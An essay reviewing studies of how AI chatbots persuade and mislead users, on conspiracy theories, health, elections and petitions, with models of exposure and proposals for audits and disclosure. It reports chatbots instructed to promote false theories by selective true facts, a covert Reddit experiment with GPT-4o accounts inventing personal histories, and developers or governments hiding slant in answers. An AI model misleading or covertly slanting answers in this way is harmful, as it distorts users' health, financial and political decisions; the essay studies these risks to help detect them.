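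In another study, researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for the theories then raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against it. When it did promote the theory, it was about two thirds as persuasive as without the instruction.

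Checking facts may not be enough, because belief still rose when only 5.9% of the model's claims for the theories were clearly false, down from 22.8% without the instruction. The model could still mislead people by picking out suspicious details and leaving out the context that explains them. Even without the instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. A person who knows a few facts about the moon landings could find all of them confirmed in such a conversation and still be misled.

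#### Which unsure people moved furthest?

Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies and used a causal forest, as in the election experiments, to look for people who were especially easy to persuade. They estimated each person's swing, the gap between that person's expected belief after hearing the case for the theory and after hearing the case against it. The average swing was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of people and 39.1 points in the most persuadable quarter.

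Of the traits with a reported effect, education was the closest to knowledge. Each standard deviation of education reduced the swing by 1.6 points (p = .042), so people one standard deviation below average would have a swing about 3 points wider than people one above. This supports the common assumption that people who know less are affected more, but the difference is small compared with the gap of nearly 22 points between the most and least movable quarters of people. Trust in AI widened the swing by 5.4 points per standard deviation, and frequent use of AI narrowed it by 4.2.

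The sample may understate the role of knowledge. People who know a conspiracy theory well have often accepted or rejected it, and the experiments excluded anyone who had done so firmly. The experiments therefore compare only people who were somewhat unsure, so they can't show how far an expert on the Kennedy assassination would have moved.

### False health answers from a friendly chatbot

People's knowledge matters more when a wrong answer could lead them to refuse treatment. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by the communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy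 against cancer.

People found the false information more credible when the chatbot had a more conversational style. Style adds no evidence, so under Petty and Cacioppo's theory it should most influence people who can't judge the medical claim. The reported results don't compare people by medical knowledge, so they don't test this.

Some participants could also check the answer. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong made no difference by itself, but people who pressed a button to verify the answer trusted it less. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to press the button did so, and they may already have been more doubtful or better informed than those who didn't. One version required everybody to press the button to continue, and comparing that version with the one that had no button would avoid this problem.

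People can also find a chatbot credible without changing their minds. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, and it gave them more facts, but their donations didn't differ. Belief in a medical claim might be easier to change, since a donation depends on values as well as facts. Still, a false answer that people rate as more credible won't necessarily mislead more of them.

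### What people learn from ordinary chatbots

Most of these chatbots had instructions to persuade or mislead. People who use an ordinary chatbot to look things up seem to learn about as much as people who use a search engine.

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of these topics, then rated all the statements again. The topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

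Doing research made people believe true statements more and false ones less. By a rough conversion, it widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, where the average gap was about 1 point. Chatbots and search engines worked equally well, though given the margin of error, chatbots could be anywhere from a third less effective to 50% more effective. People also finished about two minutes sooner with a chatbot.

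A second study, with 1,711 people, compared an ordinary chatbot with one told to persuade users and one told to support whatever they already believed. People's knowledge changed by about the same amount with all three. Luettgau and colleagues find this reassuring, but the persuasive chatbot argued for a side chosen at random. If it pushed half of its users towards a true statement and half away from it, the two effects would largely cancel out in the average. The supportive chatbot's effects could cancel out too, because it would strengthen both correct and mistaken beliefs. The result is consistent with Costello and colleagues' finding that people move substantially in both directions.

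In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found much the same in two experiments with nationally representative American samples, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google.

These experiments compare tools rather than people, so better evidence on who learns most would come from people who use a chatbot to prepare for a vote. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built for the 2024 European Parliament election that explained the issues and compared users' opinions with party programmes. Among the chatbot's 331 German users, those with less education were more likely to feel informed by it, as were those with moderately low confidence in their ability to take part in politics.

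This fits the idea that people who know less have more to gain, but the study had no control group and no test of what users had learned. The users were also unusually engaged, since 88% had already used Germany's best-known voting advice website, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible voters.

How informed people feel is a poor measure of what they know. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) treats changes in political knowledge and changes in people's confidence in their understanding as separate outcomes. The conspiracy experiments show why that is necessary, because the people who were misled felt that they had learned more. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how much new information the AI had given them, people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory averaged 6.2, while those who heard the case against one averaged 5.1.

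### When is a larger shift learning?

The two-option example gives a simple answer for factual questions. Let r be the chance that the chatbot is right. If people switch equally often whether it is right or wrong, the average change in their accuracy is:

r × s × (1 − p) − (1 − r) × s × p = s × (r − p)

People gain from following the chatbot if it is right more often than they are, and lose if it isn't. How readily they switch, s, determines only the size of the gain or loss.

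If a chatbot is right on 80% of questions, a novice who is right half the time and switches to its answer 40% of the time gains 12 points of accuracy, and switching more often would help further. An expert who is right 90% of the time and switches 20% of the time loses 2 points. If somebody steers the chatbot so that it is right only 30% of the time, the novice loses 8 points and the expert loses 12. A dishonest chatbot can therefore do more damage to experts' answers than to novices', even though experts resist it more.

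Experts can do better than this if they recognise good answers. If the expert switches 30% of the time when the chatbot is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, then with the chatbot that is right on 80% of questions, a loss of 2 points becomes a gain of about 0.6. Resisting mainly the wrong answers is more useful than resisting all of them. The security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment lost accuracy by discounting good advice, whereas the quiz takers who caught Claude in an error had evidence that its advice was unreliable.

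A factual test can still miss the harm when a chatbot misleads people with true statements. Someone might learn five accurate facts about a conspiracy theory, score higher on a quiz on them, and become more convinced of a false conclusion. To tell whether a shift in belief reflects learning, researchers have to test the conclusion as well as the facts, and ask about what the chatbot left out.

#### Opinions that have no right answer

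Opinions on policy can't be marked right or wrong, so *DeliberationBench* compares AI's influence on them with that of deliberative polls, which many people consider a fair way to change opinions. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their views on some proposals, read balanced briefings, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then give their views again. Participants also tend to gain knowledge.

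The benchmark covers 65 proposals from four American polls, on voting, climate and energy, taxes and benefits, and how AI chatbots should behave. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models weren't told to persuade anyone, and three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with them. Where the polls had made people more favourable to a proposal, these conversations tended to do the same. The pattern was statistically significant both for the proposals about AI and for the others, and it didn't appear among the people who had talked about travel.

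The match is some evidence that ordinary chatbots change opinions for reasons people might endorse after more thought. It isn't proof, because the polls and the chatbots could share a slant. Experts choose what goes into the briefings, and LLMs learn from a lot of text by similar experts. If the briefings and the chatbots leave out the same arguments, they would move people in the same direction.

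The polls brought opinions closer together, reducing their standard deviation by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points, though the difference from the control group was not quite significant (p = .07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't change significantly with the chatbots. One possible explanation is that chatbots tell people what they want to hear, whereas a poll puts them in a room with people who disagree.

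If so, some of the shift in beliefs came from people becoming surer of what they already thought. That would be a particular problem for novices, who may have formed their opinion on very little information and may be least able to tell whether an answer gives them evidence or just agrees with them.

The experiment compared people by party and initial opinion, and the match with the polls held within those groups. Comparing them by knowledge would test whether novices were learning. If they were, their opinions should shift further than other people's but in the same pattern as in the polls, with large shifts on the proposals where deliberation also changed many minds. If they were responding to a confident tone or flattery, their shifts could be just as large but would have little relation to the poll results.

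## Which users and subjects are most exposed to hidden slant?

A chatbot can't mislead people about a subject that never comes up in their conversations with it. The overall effect of a slant therefore depends on exposure as well as susceptibility, and people who are more susceptible may be less exposed.

### Combining exposure and susceptibility

The average shift in a group is:

average shift = share who meet slanted answers × shift per person reached

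Suppose a popular chatbot quietly favours one side of a pension reform. In a less informed group, 5% of people ask about the reform and each of them moves 6 points. In a better informed group, 20% ask and each moves 3 points. Then:

less informed group: 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points

better informed group: 0.20 × 3 = 0.6 points

The better informed group's beliefs shift twice as far on average, although each person in it who asks the AI shifts only half as far as someone who asks in the less informed group. The less informed group would match that average if 10% of its members asked. Even at a lower rate, it could contribute more to the shift in the whole population if it were more than twice as large.

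A slant in one company's model reaches only that company's users. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 44% used ChatGPT, while about a tenth or fewer used Grok or Claude. If ChatGPT and Grok users ask about pensions equally often, a slant in ChatGPT would reach at least four times as many people as the same slant in Grok.

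The total shift also depends on how often someone asks and how quickly the effect fades. In the British political experiments, about 40% of the shift after a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If shifts always fade at that rate and every new conversation adds its full effect, someone who asks once a month would eventually move 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times as far as after a single conversation. Someone who asks every week would move about 4.9 times as far, because only a fifth of the effect fades between conversations. A better informed person who asks weekly would then end up about 15 points from where they started, and a less informed person who asks monthly about 10.

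Those figures are probably too high, since a chatbot that repeats its arguments should persuade less each time. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the effects build up, though their test was weak. If people ask only once, timing matters more, because at the same rate of decay, a 6-point shift two months before a vote would shrink to about 1 point by polling day.

### Who asks chatbots about what?

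Three other American surveys from 2026 provide data for the first term of the formula. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked about health information. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) covers news, and *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) covers the November midterms.

| Use of AI | Share of US adults | Survey |
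|---|---|---|
| Reading AI summaries in search results | 60% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Searching for information with a chatbot | About 40% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Getting health information at least monthly | 29% | KFF |
| Getting news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% | Haner |
| Finding information about the midterms | 8% | Van Green |

Few people use AI chatbots for election information, and most who do are under 50. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 11% of adults under 50 did so, compared with 4% of older adults. Older users' beliefs would have to shift almost three times as much as younger users' for the average shift to be equal across the two age groups. Two in five of all users, or about 3% of adults, wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for.

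Polls disagree about how many people use AI for election information. Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports 21%, but its broader question covered ballot issues as well as candidates and included people who only planned to use AI. Velez and colleagues report that elections and voting made up only about 0.51% of American chatbot conversations in the last week of September 2026.

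*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 248,935 political messages from users and found that 64.7% sought information or an explanation, while most of the rest involved drafting text or processing documents. Political questions are not limited to elections. Someone who asks how a housing benefit works may not think of the question as political, and so may not be on guard against a slanted answer.

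People who follow the news seem to ask chatbots more questions. *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (The Online Citizen, 2026) summarises the Reuters Institute's international survey, in which 10% of people used chatbots for news, mainly younger and more engaged audiences. This fits the invented pension example, although engagement is only a rough guide to knowledge. Young people may also combine high exposure with weak party loyalties. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, notes that AI is popular among young and first-time voters, who are more likely than others to switch parties.

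Health looks different because about three in ten people at every level of education and income told KFF that they used AI for health information at least monthly. When groups use AI equally, one whose users shift twice as far also shifts twice as far on average. So if AI answers do shift less informed people most, that matters more for health than for elections. General chatbot use is less even. Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of lower-income adults and 66% of upper-income adults used chatbots, so lower-income users would have to shift 1.6 times as far for the two groups to shift equally on average.

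There is less evidence about money and shopping. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) lists the main uses in the Pew survey, including medical advice (20%) and diet and fitness (20%), but it doesn't list money or shopping, which presumably fall under searching for information.

AI search summaries have the widest reach because people can see them without choosing to use a chatbot. Someone who searches for a food additive or a local candidate may read a summary at the top of the page without wanting an AI's view. The gap in exposure between interested and uninterested people is therefore probably smaller for summaries than for chatbots, though people still have to search for the subject.

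### How often do people check the answers?

Checking an AI answer can undo its slant, but many people don't check. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health and 58% of those who had asked about their mental health did not follow up with a doctor or other professional. Some may have checked elsewhere. Others had few alternatives, since 32% of low-income users gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason for asking AI, compared with a fifth of all users. Uninsured people were also about twice as likely as insured people to ask AI about mental health.

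Users who can't afford a second medical opinion are more exposed to slant in the first one, however much they know. They don't necessarily know less about health than other users, and many have lived with a condition for years.

Checking a news answer usually means opening the original article. The Global Investigative Journalism Network cites a Reuters Institute finding that 42% of chatbot users always or often click through to the sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the figure at only 4%. The two figures agree if The Decoder's is a share of everyone surveyed, because 10% use chatbots for news and 42% of that 10% is about 4%.

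People who use AI are fairly sure they can spot errors. In a KFF poll, 69% of those who used it for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true information from false, compared with 51% of people who used it less or not at all. When the polling centre AP-NORC (2026) asked Americans about information in general, only 37% said it was easy to know whether it was true. Neither poll tested people's ability to judge information, so the users may be better judges or merely more trusting.

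Among people who ever get news from chatbots, 57% told Pew that they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. They may still miss slant, because a one-sided answer can be free of errors. Clicking on its sources won't help if the chatbot chose sources that favour one side.

### What does it cost to reach a voter?

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to combine reach and persuasion in one estimate. They used Zaller's two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and estimated the cost of each. The same team later compared frontier models with campaign videos.

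In their first experiment, 5,198 Americans watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should get in-state college tuition, or discussed the proposal with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher's video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The effect on a broader index of three immigration questions lasted better, falling from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale for the chatbot, with almost identical figures for the teacher's video.

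Chen and colleagues then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot without the captive audience of a survey. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations. With about five cents of computing for each, a conversation cost $3.68. They assumed that each one would have the same lasting effect as in the experiment:

cost per persuaded voter = $3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74

Paying people a dollar to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific reduced it to $48. For comparison, they estimated that showing a campaign video on YouTube costs about five cents a time. They assumed that a video in real life has only 1% of its effect in a survey, where researchers tell people to pay attention. Its lasting effect would then be 0.05 percentage points:

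cost per persuaded voter = $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100

The chatbot's apparent advantage depends almost entirely on the 1% figure used for the video, the lowest that any of twelve experts suggested. At the experts' median of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot estimate has no discount, although people who answer an advertisement may be harder to persuade than paid participants. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two differently and present the exercise as a way of setting bounds. Newer models have since outperformed campaign videos, but not by enough to close that gap.

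The figures on reach are more reliable. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Even if each of those 73 people permanently moved 5 points, the average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement would be 0.04 points.

A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't face these costs, because its users come to it with their own questions. A developer slanting those answers therefore poses a very different risk from a campaign trying to draw voters into conversation, and the costs Chen and colleagues report apply only to the campaign.

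### Changing minds and changing behaviour

A shift on a survey scale matters more if people act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, recruited 14,779 UK adults and had LLMs urge them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. The LLMs raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

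The conversations also changed attitudes, but the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

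Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that research on attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. The correlations alone support this only weakly because they compare so few conditions. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight, a correlation of 0.18 has an interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which leaves little variation to explain. A more informative finding is that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who did.

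This suggests that hidden slant could do harm that attitude surveys would miss. A chatbot that praises one party to that party's own supporters might get more of them to donate or vote without changing any of their opinions. Previous knowledge may offer little protection, since providing information didn't seem to be what made people sign. Both points are inferences, because the LLMs in these experiments openly asked for a signature, and signing a petition takes less effort than most political action.

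### Why is AI persuasion hard to find outside experiments?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that elections show no sign of the effects one might expect if chatbots can move people by 10 points in a few minutes. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that money, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of the people it contacted. OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models covered five operations, none of which had reached a substantial real audience.

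Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy because participants agree to read long messages, treat the chatbot as a credible source, and may not hold their beliefs very strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise considers being persuasive easier than getting somebody's attention, and changing an established view harder still.

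The case on the other side rests partly on evidence that AI can persuade people to give money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in another version of the study with expert debaters, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the donations were fractions of a pound, but also thinks that experiments may understate what AI can do, because ethical rules stop researchers from letting it lie.

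Linch's main example is a covert test on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Researchers from Zurich ran accounts that used GPT-4o, some of which invented personal histories, such as being a trauma counsellor. The accounts were better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users. When OpenAI had people rate similar arguments by the same model, it beat only about 78% of human writers. The comparison is loose, since changing minds and impressing raters are different outcomes, and the forum attracts people who are willing to reconsider. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact, and guesses that AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined.

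The midterm results can't settle the question because the expected effects are too small to detect. If 1.7% of the voters contacted by a campaign's chatbot replied, and each of them moved 10 points, the average shift among everyone contacted would be 0.17 points. That shift would be undetectable in an election where the polls were off by four points. The failure of AI-made advertisements also reveals little about the effects of conversations with AI.

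The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that AI persuades people who pay attention to it. The petition researchers also suspect that limited exposure is the main obstacle to persuasion. Hidden slant in an ordinary chatbot partly avoids this obstacle, because users are already paying attention and have asked for an answer. But the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that this attention makes little difference unless people are discussing the slanted subject itself.

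### Comparing subjects

Four tests help identify the subjects where a slanted answer could do the most damage: whether few people hold firm opinions, they have few other sources, answers are hard to check, and somebody has a motive to slant them. The table applies these tests to four subjects. "Evidence" means that an experiment, survey or documented case bears on the entry, and "inference" means that the entry is only a judgement.

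| Subject | Few firm opinions | Few rival sources | Hard to check | Motive to slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local ballot measures | Often (some evidence) | Often (inference) | Partly (inference) | Strong for people with money at stake (inference) |
| Product advice | Usually (inference) | Seldom (inference) | Depends on the product (inference) | Strong for sellers (inference) |
| Health | Depends on the question (inference) | For people without access to a doctor (evidence) | Often (some evidence) | Strong for sellers of treatments (inference) |
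| Foreign affairs | For distant countries (inference) | For distant countries (inference) | Usually (inference) | Strong for governments (evidence) |

Local ballot measures do badly on most of the tests. The large effects on the Massachusetts psychedelics question suggest that opinions on such measures change easily, although that was a statewide vote. A county bond to rebuild a water plant may get one newspaper article, or none. Voters can check its public text and price, but a forecast of its effect on water bills is much harder to check. A contractor or developer could gain millions. Exposure is probably low, since few people ask chatbots about elections, but a few hundred ballots can decide a local vote.

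Product advice, by contrast, is usually easy to check, because shoppers can read reviews and return what they buy. If a chatbot recommends poor headphones, its user will know within a week. But the motive to slant is strong, because a seller might pay for a recommendation, and feedback is far slower for a pension fund or an insurance policy. Someone may discover only after twenty years that the fees were too high. Financial advice is therefore more like health advice than like advice on headphones, and a person who knows little about investing has few ways to notice that the chatbot left out the cheapest option.

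The experiment with search summaries by Xu and colleagues is the closest evidence for both products and health, since it covered raw milk and artificial sweeteners, which people buy. The effects were modest, but many people ask about health. KFF's 29% is more than three times the share who asked about the midterms, so a slant on health would need only about a quarter of the effect per person to produce the same average shift as a slant on the midterms. This applies only to a slant across health answers in general, such as a preference for drugs over other treatments. A slant on one rare disease would reach few people, but those people might depend on the answer.

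People also hold some health opinions more firmly than others. Many have made up their minds about vaccines, but hardly anyone has a view on two similar blood pressure drugs until a doctor offers them. Slanted answers would probably sway people more easily about the drugs, even though researchers give vaccines more attention.

In foreign affairs, the best-documented part of the risk is that governments have a motive to slant answers. The influence operations that Tadepalli describes came from Russia, China and Iran and failed to find an audience, so a government might prefer to influence the answers of a chatbot that people already use. Most people can't check a claim about a border dispute from their own experience, though they often have firm opinions about a war that involves their own country. The most exposed questions are probably those about places that seldom make the news until a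 crisis sends many people to a chatbot at once.

Users seem most susceptible to hidden slant on local ballot measures and little-known foreign disputes. Slant in health and financial advice probably matters more overall, because many more people ask about these subjects and a wrong decision can harm their health or lose them money. This ranking is an inference, and it would change if people began to ask chatbots how to vote as often as they ask about symptoms.

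### Audits, disclosure and help for users

Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask chatbots the same questions over time to catch answers that become more political. The comparison of subjects implies that auditors should choose questions by topic rather than rely on well-known disputes between left and right. A model could be balanced on abortion and gun control and still favour one side of a zoning vote. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the same model can lean in different directions on different topics, so an average across topics could hide its slants.

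Such an audit needs about 200 independent answers per topic for an 80% chance of detecting a model that favours one side 60% of the time instead of half. Detecting a 55% lean takes about 800. At five cents a conversation, as in Chen and colleagues' trial, the answers would cost $10 to $40 per topic. Judging them costs more, because only somebody who knows the subject can tell what an answer has left out. Using another LLM as the judge would save money, but it might miss the same omissions.

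Auditors also need to test models with the kinds of requests users make. A model may give a balanced reply to a survey question about tax policy but a slanted one when someone asks for help with a letter about their tax bill. Companies could share anonymous counts of what people ask about, so that auditors could give more weight to topics that many users raise but few audits cover.

Labelling an answer as AI-generated is a weak disclosure. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it told people it was an AI or a human participant. Users need to know who has an interest in the answer. A chatbot that recommends an investment fund could state that the fund's owner pays the developer. Developers could also publish the instructions they give their models on contested subjects, though this would not reveal a slant that came from training. Specific disclosures like these should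 reduce trust in honest answers less than a general warning would, but no experiment has compared the two for hidden slant.

Help for users should depend more on their situation than on their education, since a lawyer may know nothing about heart drugs and a nurse may know nothing about county bonds. Telling people to see a doctor is of little use if they are asking about symptoms because they can't afford one, but a free nurse helpline would give them a second source. First-time voters could get a link to an official guide with the arguments on both sides. Many people never look beyond the first answer, so the strongest opposing argument may be most useful in the answer itself.
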